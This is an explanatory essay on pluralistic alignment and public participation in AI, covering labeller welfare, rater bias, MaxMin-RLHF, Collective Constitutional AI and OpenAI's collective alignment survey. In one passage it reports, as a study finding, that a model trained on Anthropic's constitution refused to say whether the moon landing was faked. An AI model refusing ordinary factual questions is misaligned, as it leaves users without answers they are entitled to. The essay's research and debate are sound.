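People have to read and label abusive text to train a filter that detects it. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an OpenAI contractor, took home less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture. Their labels were used to help build a detector that kept such material from ChatGPT's users. Workers told the magazine that the work had left them mentally scarred. Making ChatGPT safer for its users moved some of the harm to people with much less money and choice.

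The medical evidence is stronger for content moderation, which is a similar job. In December 2024, the *Guardian* reported that a doctor had diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content in Kenya. The diagnoses formed part of a lawsuit against Meta and the same contractor. They suggest that the danger to labellers is real, but they can't be used to estimate how many labellers fall ill, because people who sue are more likely to be ill than their colleagues, and moderators see videos as well as text.

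Outsiders can't easily tell how much conditions for data workers have improved, because few developers mention these workers in their release reports. A company could publish hourly pay, daily limits on disturbing material and the results of independent health checks without revealing anything about its models.

Companies can also replace some raters with AI systems. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that ranking answers with a language model costs a tenth as much as paying people. This spares workers from reading the answers, but it also takes away their wages. The 20 people who objected to the wedding joke would no longer be outvoted, because they would have no vote at all. In one method, Anthropic's researchers asked the judging model which answer a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. If the judging model has learned to associate a dialect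 with rudeness, its rankings will pass that prejudice on to the model being trained.

### Three forms of pluralism

A developer who knows which prejudice to look for can train against it directly. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B to give both tweets in a pair the score it had first given the standard English one. When the model scored tweets separately, this reduced the gap for about half of the traits and increased it for others. Results were also inconsistent when the model compared tweets side by side. Even a perfect version would help only where two texts should be treated alike, so it wouldn't resolve cases like the joke, where people want different things.

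Pluralistic alignment tries to deal with such disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms:

- An **Overton** pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable at a given time. Asked whether to eat meat, the model would set out several positions.
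- A **steerable** model can take on a particular perspective when someone asks it to. A Catholic school could have it answer from within Catholic teaching.
- A **distributional** model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of a country's adults oppose a policy, the model opposes it in 30% of its replies.

Each form of pluralism needs a different test. For the Overton form, a tester lists the reasonable answers to a question and checks how many appear in the model's reply. For the steerable form, the tester asks the model for a perspective and has people who hold it judge the result. For the distributional form, the tester asks the model the same survey question many times and measures how far the distribution of its answers is from the population's. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, based on their own and others' experiments, that standard alignment may reduce distributional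 pluralism. The wedding joke example shows one way this can happen, because any penalty weight below 1 makes the model's answers more lopsided than the raters'.

None of the three clearly solves the problem of the joke. An Overton model would offer both X and Y, so it would still mock the accent. A distributional model would tell the demeaning joke four times in five, which might help a researcher simulating a survey but wouldn't help a wedding guest. A steerable model could avoid the joke for users who asked it to, but another user could still ask for X and read it out to the guests. Members of the minority would also have to reveal who they are to be treated decently, and Haq and Saldías's results suggest that revealing this can lead to worse service.

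Pluralistic methods work well for questions on which people can tolerate each other's answers, but less well when people disagree about how one group talks about another.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach keeps the rewards but changes how the developer combines them. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training a separate reward model for each group of raters and then choosing the language model whose least satisfied group does best. In symbols, the developer maximises

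min over groups *g* of (average reward for *g*) − β × (distance from the original model)

The groups don't have to be known in advance. An algorithm can start with rough guesses, assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeat.

For the wedding joke, let a polite refusal count as zero. Suppose the majority would score X at 2 and Y at 1, while the minority would score X at −2 and Y at 1:

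| Answer | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | −2 | 1.2 | −2 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging picks X, and protecting the worst-off group picks Y. The majority gives up one point and still gets a joke it likes.

The weakness of this method is that paired comparisons don't show where zero is. Adding 5 to both of the minority's scores leaves every comparison the same, because the gap between X and Y is still 3. But the minority now scores X at 3 and Y at 6, so the majority appears to be worse off and the method picks X. To protect the right group, the developer needs more than comparisons, for instance by having everyone rate how much better or worse each answer is than a refusal. Groups would then have an incentive to exaggerate.

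Someone also has to decide which groups to consider. An algorithm that sorts raters by their choices will find groups that often disagree, but may miss a small community that agrees with everyone else except when an answer insults it. Research gives limited help in choosing the groups. In *Whose Safety?*, 137 of the 254 papers focused on race mention only "racial or ethnic minorities", without naming a community.

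The size of a group makes no difference to the method either. This protects a small minority from mockery, but it would also let a tiny group with extreme demands control every answer. If one rater in a thousand strongly objects to any mention of evolution, the worst-off rule could leave the other 999 with a poor biology tutor.

### Claims and roles

Some philosophers think the mistake is to start from preferences at all. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A matter of principle? AI alignment as the fair treatment of claims*, argue that an AI system has to be justifiable to everyone its actions affect, including people who never use it. They reject both following users' intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless" as complete accounts of alignment, because neither explains how to settle conflicts among people with different beliefs about what is valuable. The right target, in their view,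 is a set of principles that comes out of a fair process. (How the public might take part in one is a separate question.)

On this view, the 20 raters can do more than vote. They can ask why a product should mock them to amuse other people, and they couldn't be expected to accept "80% of our raters found it funny" as a reason. The majority has a weaker complaint about losing X, since it can have another joke. The approach also covers people who never rated anything, such as a tenant whose landlord uses the model. Its main difficulty is that it doesn't give engineers a number to maximise. Even if a fair process produces the principle that a chatbot should respect everybody, people can still disagree about whether a particular joke breaks it.

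Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. They propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people concerned should negotiate and agree on those standards. People already judge each other by the standards of their roles. A librarian should help a reader find a book the librarian dislikes, and a doctor shouldn't prescribe antibiotics for a cold because the patient prefers them. A sensible speechwriter would leave the accent out of a speech if some of the guests might have it.

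Drawing on social science, Dönmez and Falenska describe values as broad priorities and norms as expectations about how to behave in a particular role and setting. They found that research on optimising for preferences generally captures these concepts only indirectly, through ratings. For example, if a rater prefers a response that contains a joke, her choice doesn't show whether she thinks the joke is acceptable in a speech or merely found it funny at her desk.

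But established roles can carry old prejudices. Some landlords long treated screening callers by accent as normal, and many employers still regard standard English as simply "professional". A hiring assistant that followed those employers' norm would mark down the same speakers that a prejudiced reward model does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that those speakers are among the people who should negotiate the norm, but then the result depends on how much power the speakers have in the negotiation. The role of a general-purpose assistant is also hard to define, since the same system may both tutor students and screen tenants.

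### Values that should not count

All these proposals face the objection that some values don't deserve accommodation. Suppose 80 raters prefer a speech that welcomes an immigrant family and 20 prefer one that insults the family. The reward gap is again ln 4. A method that protects the 20 people with the accent because they are a minority would also protect the 20 who prefer the insult, and a distributional model would produce the insulting speech one time in five.

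One reply is to limit pluralism to reasonable views, as Sorensen and colleagues do for the Overton form. People would then dispute which views are reasonable. Almost everyone would exclude a demand for slavery, but many would disagree about traditional religious teaching on homosexuality. If the developer alone draws the line, a company is again deciding whose values count.

A more principled reply is to separate preferences about one's own life from preferences about how other people should be treated. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the second kind external preferences and argued that counting them fails to treat people as equals, because a person's treatment then depends on how others regard her. The raters with the accent object to their own treatment, while the bigots want somebody else to be treated worse. Gabriel and Keeling's approach leads to a similar result, since the immigrant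 family could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the insult. The distinction isn't always clear, though. A parent who doesn't want a chatbot to discuss sex with her child has a preference about someone else's treatment, and most people think it should be given some weight.

How a model uses a value also matters. A chatbot can explain a religious doctrine to a student writing an essay, and even argue for it on request, without using it to decide which tenants a landlord should accept. A model can therefore keep a view out of its decisions about other people and still discuss it. This difference is hard for a model to learn when training uses a single reward for every use, unless the raters know what each answer is for.

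## What changes when affected communities take part?

Public input has changed how language models answer questions, but in the best-known exercises the developer chose what to ask and which suggestions to adopt. Communities have had more control when they built the technology themselves or held data that others wanted. Participatory methods let affected people help choose, design or judge an AI system, through anything from a short survey to the right to refuse it.

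### Three degrees of power

In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues trace participation in technology to two traditions. In the 1970s and 1980s, Scandinavian researchers wanted workers to have more control over their pay and tasks, and helped unions negotiate with employers about new machines. In the same decades, American companies took up participatory design to make better office products more cheaply. A typist who tested a word processor for one of these companies might have got a better machine, but she had no say in whether her employer would use it to employ fewer typists.

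Birhane and colleagues describe three AI projects that show the same range. The Data Cards Playbook, a set of exercises for documenting datasets, is mainly a way to consult people, who have fixed roles and clear tasks such as reviewing a draft description of the data. This can improve the documentation, but it leaves little room to ask whether anyone should build the system, even though a well-documented dataset could still help a government track refugees.

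Masakhane, an online community that works on African languages, is closer to co-design. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined its translation project, which had no entry requirements or fixed roles. They voted on meeting agendas, collected and checked translations, built models and judged the output. The project produced 46 benchmarks, most of them for translation from English into African languages.

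In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days for the Te Hiku project, enough to build a speech recogniser. They then kept the recordings from companies. Under their protocols, only Māori may build technology that uses the data, and it must directly benefit Māori people.

This power to refuse came from holding something that others wanted and couldn't easily get elsewhere. Few people harmed by AI are in that position. If an algorithm rejects a woman's loan application, she has nothing to withhold, because the bank already has her records and can train its next model on other customers' data.

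### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The first large attempt to train a language model on rules from the public was based on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model replaces some human raters and judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is more transparent than ordinary RLHF, because anyone can read and debate the principles, whereas the reasons behind crowdworkers' choices are hard to see.

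Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the public to write the list. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology. The process had seven steps:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers turned away people with no familiarity with generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.
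2. The participants went to a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution.
3. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers took out duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything the method couldn't use, 275 statements remained.
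4. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by its support in both.
5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution.
6. They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
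7. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

The score in the fourth step, called group-aware consensus, multiplies the share of each group that agrees:

GAC = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Each statement's score was the product of the two groups' agreement rates, and a statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. If 95% of one group and 75% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.71, and the statement would narrowly fail despite support from a large majority of participants. Multiplying the rates favours statements that both groups can accept over statements that are popular with only one.

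### What the public's rules changed

The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on answers that disabled people can use. It also tended to describe what the model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what to avoid.

The models behaved differently in ways that fit these rules. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer, while the public's model explained at length why scientists accept that it happened. The models also took a test of social bias, which asks questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. For example, it asks which of two people struggled with a phone when the reader knows only that one is old and the other young, and a biased model guesses from the stereotype. The public's model scored better in all nine categories,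 with a comparatively large improvement for disability.

The improvement didn't seem to make the model less capable. It scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge, against 72.4% for the other model, and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 85.2%. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. Their judgments of harm put the models 22 Elo points apart, which means one would win about 53% of comparisons, a difference few users would notice. It is unclear which model did better, because Huang and colleagues call this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another.

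On a political opinion survey, the model trained on the public's rules gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of both conservative and liberal Americans. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it declined to give an opinion more often. People with strong views may still want a chatbot to avoid giving opinions, so a model trained on the public's rules won't necessarily answer as the public would.

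It is hard to tell which principle had which effect, because the researchers trained only one model on each constitution and had no direct measure of whether a model follows its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, notes that nobody had investigated how closely a model follows a specific one. The bias scores are encouraging, but they come from a benchmark, and nobody checked whether disabled people found the new model easier to use.

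When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the models' constitution. Anthropic, not the participants, decided to adopt the principle.

### OpenAI's survey

A year later, OpenAI used a different method for *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries helped the company check the rules in its Model Spec. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all of them could read English. Each participant read between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree, but not the Spec itself. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good reply.

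OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about the limits of speech, such as political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds. If the figure counts pairs of answers, a model that guessed would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

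OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. However, the researcher's method wouldn't scale to a million participants, because a researcher couldn't read all their explanations.

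OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, OpenAI didn't adopt the participants' preferences on erotica and on political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI's stated concerns included large-scale political manipulation, which someone judging one conversation at a time would have no reason to consider.

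OpenAI did not show the participants its final proposals, and says its interpretation may not match what they meant. Checking with them would have taken little extra work, since the company had already recruited them.

### Who answers, and what they can choose

Other researchers have collected public preferences without using them to write rules. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models about subjects of their choice and rate the replies. The data link each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so a developer can check whether a model with high average ratings gets low ratings from older women or from people in a particular country. Kirk and colleagues showed that the choice of raters can affect which model ranks highest.

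What people can express also depends on the answers they are given to compare. Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons of AI answers, made by people in five countries. The researchers found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. If a model offers a Brazilian grandmother four versions of the same individualistic advice about her family, her ranking can't show that she wanted something else. The researchers therefore deliberately generated sets of answers that differed from each other. In the OpenAI survey, too, people could rank only what the company had written, although they could use their explanations to say what was wrong with it.

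In PRISM and Community Alignment, people answered alone. STELA (Bergman and colleagues, 2024), several of whose researchers were at Google DeepMind, instead held group discussions with four historically underrepresented communities in the United States. Participants looked at a language model's answers and talked about what was wrong with them and which rules might help. A discussion gives people time to explain why an answer bothers them and to change their minds. But it is slow, includes few people, and lets a confident speaker sway the group.

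### What communities notice

Community-written tests can find harms that general benchmarks miss. Felkner and colleagues (2023) built the WinoQueer benchmark from a survey that asked LGBTQ+ people about the stereotypes they faced. They turned the answers into pairs of sentences and found that language models generally gave a stereotype a higher probability when it was about a queer person than when it was about a straight one. A bias test built on pronouns and occupations, like those many developers use, could not have found this.

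The same study offers some of the best evidence that it matters whose words a developer uses to train a model. Felkner and colleagues found that further training on social media posts by LGBTQ+ people reduced the models' bias more than further training on news articles about them.

Disabled people have found problems that are harder to score. Gadiraju and colleagues (2023) ran 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a chatbot and discussed its replies. Participants rarely called a reply blatantly offensive. They more often objected to familiar patterns, such as stories that present a disabled person as inspiring for getting through the day, or in which someone without a disability comes to the rescue. A filter that looks for insults would probably pass most of these replies and might rate them as kind.

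The sample was small, and other disabled people might like some of the stories. But such a study is meant to discover what to look for. Once the focus groups have described a pattern, researchers can ask a thousand disabled people how much it bothers them and measure how often a model produces it.

### Unpaid work and cover for decisions

Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn that much of what is called participation is labour. People who label images or solve puzzles to prove they aren't robots help to train AI systems, often without pay or without knowing it. Birhane and colleagues give the example of ImageNet. More than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries helped to sort its images, about 14 million in total, but had no influence over the dataset's purpose.

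Unpaid participation isn't necessarily exploitative. Masakhane's participants, for example, organised themselves and decided what to work on. But Birhane and colleagues point out that a company with more money and computing power could later use the community's shared data to build products, keep the profits and become the recognised authority on African languages. Te Hiku's protocols protect against this, but they also make it harder for well-meaning outsiders to help, so a community has to decide whether it is more worried about neglect or exploitation.

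Sloane and colleagues also worry about "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses a consultation to justify a decision it has already made. The problem is much older than AI. Birhane and colleagues describe how British colonial administrators in the 1920s governed through local chiefs, which made it look as if local people had a part in colonial rule.

One way to check whether participation is a sham is to ask whether the organisers could have received an answer they didn't want, and what they did if they received one. Neither large experiment was a sham by that standard. The public's constitution differed from Anthropic's in about half of its concepts, and the researchers published both. OpenAI disclosed that people disagreed with it about politics and sex, said that it had rejected some of their proposals, and released the data. But the organisers had limited the questions before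 anyone took part. They asked participants how a chatbot should reply, not whether a bank should use it to assess loans or whether the company should build a more powerful one.

Some suggestions fell outside the limits for technical reasons. The moderators of the constitution exercise removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Removing it was reasonable for a training experiment, but people who wanted a reporting system had made a sensible request about the product. The request was dropped because the researchers could change only the constitution.

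### Local people and general-purpose models

Participation has usually worked best on something specific, such as a bus timetable or a hospital's appointment system. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Suresh and colleagues argue that general-purpose models are poorly suited to this approach. Such a model can affect patients, tenants, journalists and schoolchildren in many countries, and its developer can't hold a meaningful discussion with all of them. If the developer asks them only about general principles, they will tend to agree on ones too vague to settle a dispute.

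A weakness of the public's constitution is that its rules can conflict. Almost everyone can agree that a chatbot should be respectful and unbiased, but an honest answer may offend someone. Huang and colleagues included each rule independently and left the model to resolve such conflicts.

Suresh and colleagues propose a layer between the general model and the finished product, containing data, tests and rules for a whole field to share, such as medicine, finance or journalism. For the welfare chatbot discussed earlier, claimants and caseworkers from many towns could write shared test cases, including one about a carer whose hours change every week, and rules on when to pass a question to a person. Every benefits office could then use them with whatever model it had bought. Participants would be advising on something they know, and no office would have to start from nothing.

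A shared middle layer seems the most promising answer to the problem of scale, but it can't fix every flaw in the general model beneath it. If that model misunderstands a dialect, the claimants' tests will reveal the failure, but perhaps only the developer can correct it. Someone also has to pay for the shared layer and keep it up to date, and it has no obvious owner. Companies that benefit from it may wait for others to contribute.

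*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists other ways local people could influence a general model. A community could describe its customs in the model's standing instructions, or write sample questions and answers for further training. It could also write guidelines for the people or models that rate answers, but then someone else would have to interpret them. François and colleagues prefer to give the community the tools directly. With an open-weight model, the community could use them without asking the developer, though it would still need computers and technical skill.

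### A sample in place of the people harmed

Representative samples are good for finding out what a population thinks, but they include few members of any small community. If a disability affects one adult in 500, a sample of 1,002 people will contain about two who have it. Even if those two explain a problem carefully, hundreds of people who have never experienced it will vote on their proposal.

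*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus was meant to prevent this, and it would for a minority that voted differently from everyone else on many questions. The software would put that minority in its own group, and any rule that none of its members agreed with would score zero.

But the software groups people by their votes, and a community whose members disagree about most things will be spread across the groups. Suppose a minority makes up 14% of both groups and every member rejects a rule that everyone else accepts. The rule scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, and is still included. Black Americans are roughly that share of the population, so even a unanimous objection from Black participants might not have kept a rule out. The researchers couldn't check, because the survey company's tools didn't let them balance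 the sample by race.

Excluding people unfamiliar with generative AI creates a further gap, because a system can reject someone's job application even if they have never heard of it. Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching and more time for discussion in communities with little experience of AI, which would be fairer than leaving them out.

*Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the people a project will affect should judge whether it does any good, and that researchers should treat them as partners throughout. It proposes asking whether a project gives people, especially the most vulnerable, more real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value, rather than adding up everyone's benefits. This test comes from the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum.

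The approach also helps with a problem that surveys tend to miss. Bondi and colleagues note that people's preferences depend on their circumstances. A claimant who has struggled for years to reach a welfare office by phone may welcome a chatbot that answers at once, even if its advice costs her money. A facilitator could ask what she would want if the office also had enough staff.

Consulting affected communities raises the question of who speaks for them. Birhane and colleagues point out that invitations usually miss the worst-off, who may have little free time, read poorly or lack the right contacts. They also note that the word "community" can hide differences in power. For example, the leaders of a neighbourhood association may own their homes, while the people a tenant-screening system rejects have had to move away. A representative sample at least gives each type of person a known chance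 of selection. The two methods work well together, with the affected group identifying the problems and a wider sample showing how others would respond to the proposed solutions.

### Who has the last word

The exercises differ most in what happened when participants and organisers disagreed:

| Exercise | What participants did | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Data Cards Playbook | Reviewed datasets in fixed roles | The organisation using the playbook |
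| Collective Constitutional AI | Wrote and voted on rules | The researchers, then Anthropic for its products |
| OpenAI's survey | Ranked answers and explained why | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| STELA | Discussed a model's answers | The researchers |
| Masakhane | Set agendas, gathered data, built and tested models | The participants, though others could reuse the results |
| Te Hiku | Recorded and annotated speech | The Māori community |

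Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision. A thousand people who spend an hour on a survey aren't accountable for the consequences, and they may not know about a risk that the company's security team has seen. OpenAI notes that participants judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or emotional reliance on chatbots. If participants made the final decision, a well-organised campaign might also gain control of the process.

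The argument shows that someone with more information and responsibility should review the public's proposals, but that doesn't have to be the company that profits from the result. Birhane and colleagues warn that participation run by private organisations can't replace democratic politics. Decisions about matters such as law enforcement need a legislature, whose members citizens can vote out, unlike OpenAI's reviewers. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in methods like collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but for now collective alignment gives people only an advisory role.

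### The reasons for asking anyway

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University held the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco. In their report on the meeting, François and colleagues give four reasons to seek collective input despite such problems.

One argument for participation is that the people who use a system, or live with its effects, know things its developers don't. The focus groups of disabled people support this well, because participants described harms that a search for insults would miss.

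Outsiders can also offset a company's conflicts of interest, but only if the company can't ignore their input. OpenAI's employees chose the prompts for its survey and reviewed the results, so the survey did little to counter any bias the company has towards its own products. An independent panel that chose the prompts would do more to counter that bias.

François and colleagues also argue that people affected by AI should have a voice in it as a matter of democratic principle. This holds even if their involvement doesn't improve the system, just as citizens keep the vote when they choose bad governments. But a right to a voice is hard to satisfy by consulting a sample of people, since almost none of those affected will be invited.

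Finally, François and colleagues argue that public input strengthens universities, public laboratories and independent researchers. Both companies' exercises produced public data that others can study. But Masakhane's experience suggests that the organisations best able to exploit open data are often the large companies that François and colleagues want to counterbalance.

None of this shows how much participation reduces harm once people are using a system. Birhane and colleagues think some benefits of participation, such as new skills and a sense of power, come gradually and are hard to count. They add that a simple comparison of costs and benefits may therefore make participation look wasteful. That is true, but a welfare office can count how many people miss out on money they are eligible for. The workplace experiments that Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund wants to support could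 provide similar evidence about jobs.

### When participation can work

Participants need a real decision to make. Before consulting them, the organiser should be able to say what will happen if they say no. For example, a ministry planning a benefits chatbot could promise not to launch it until a panel of claimants has tested it on their own cases and is satisfied with the answers. If the ministry has already announced a launch date, it would do better to call the exercise user testing.

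The panel also has to start early. Once the ministry has signed a contract, claimants can improve the wording of the chatbot's answers, but it is too late for them to propose spending the money on phone staff instead. A language model's developer has already chosen its training data and purpose by the time most people see it, so public input can change only the last stages of development.

People with low wages or children to look after may be unable to take part without pay. François and colleagues cite research which found that offering money can make people less willing to donate blood. That finding may not apply here, because donating blood takes an hour and helps a patient, whereas advising on a chatbot may take weeks and help a company. At $15.50 an hour, the minimum that applied to the raters in the constitution experiment, paying a thousand people for half an hour would cost $7,750,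 so developers can hardly claim they cannot afford it. Paying 20 claimants for 50 hours each would cost a ministry $15,500.

Finally, participants need a way to contest the result. The organiser can show them the final rules, explain in writing why it rejected any of their proposals, and let them publish a dissent. If the system affects people's income or freedom, participants should also be able to take the dispute to an independent body, such as an ombudsman or a court. They should keep this right after launch, because a panel may approve a chatbot and discover months later that it gives carers the wrong advice.
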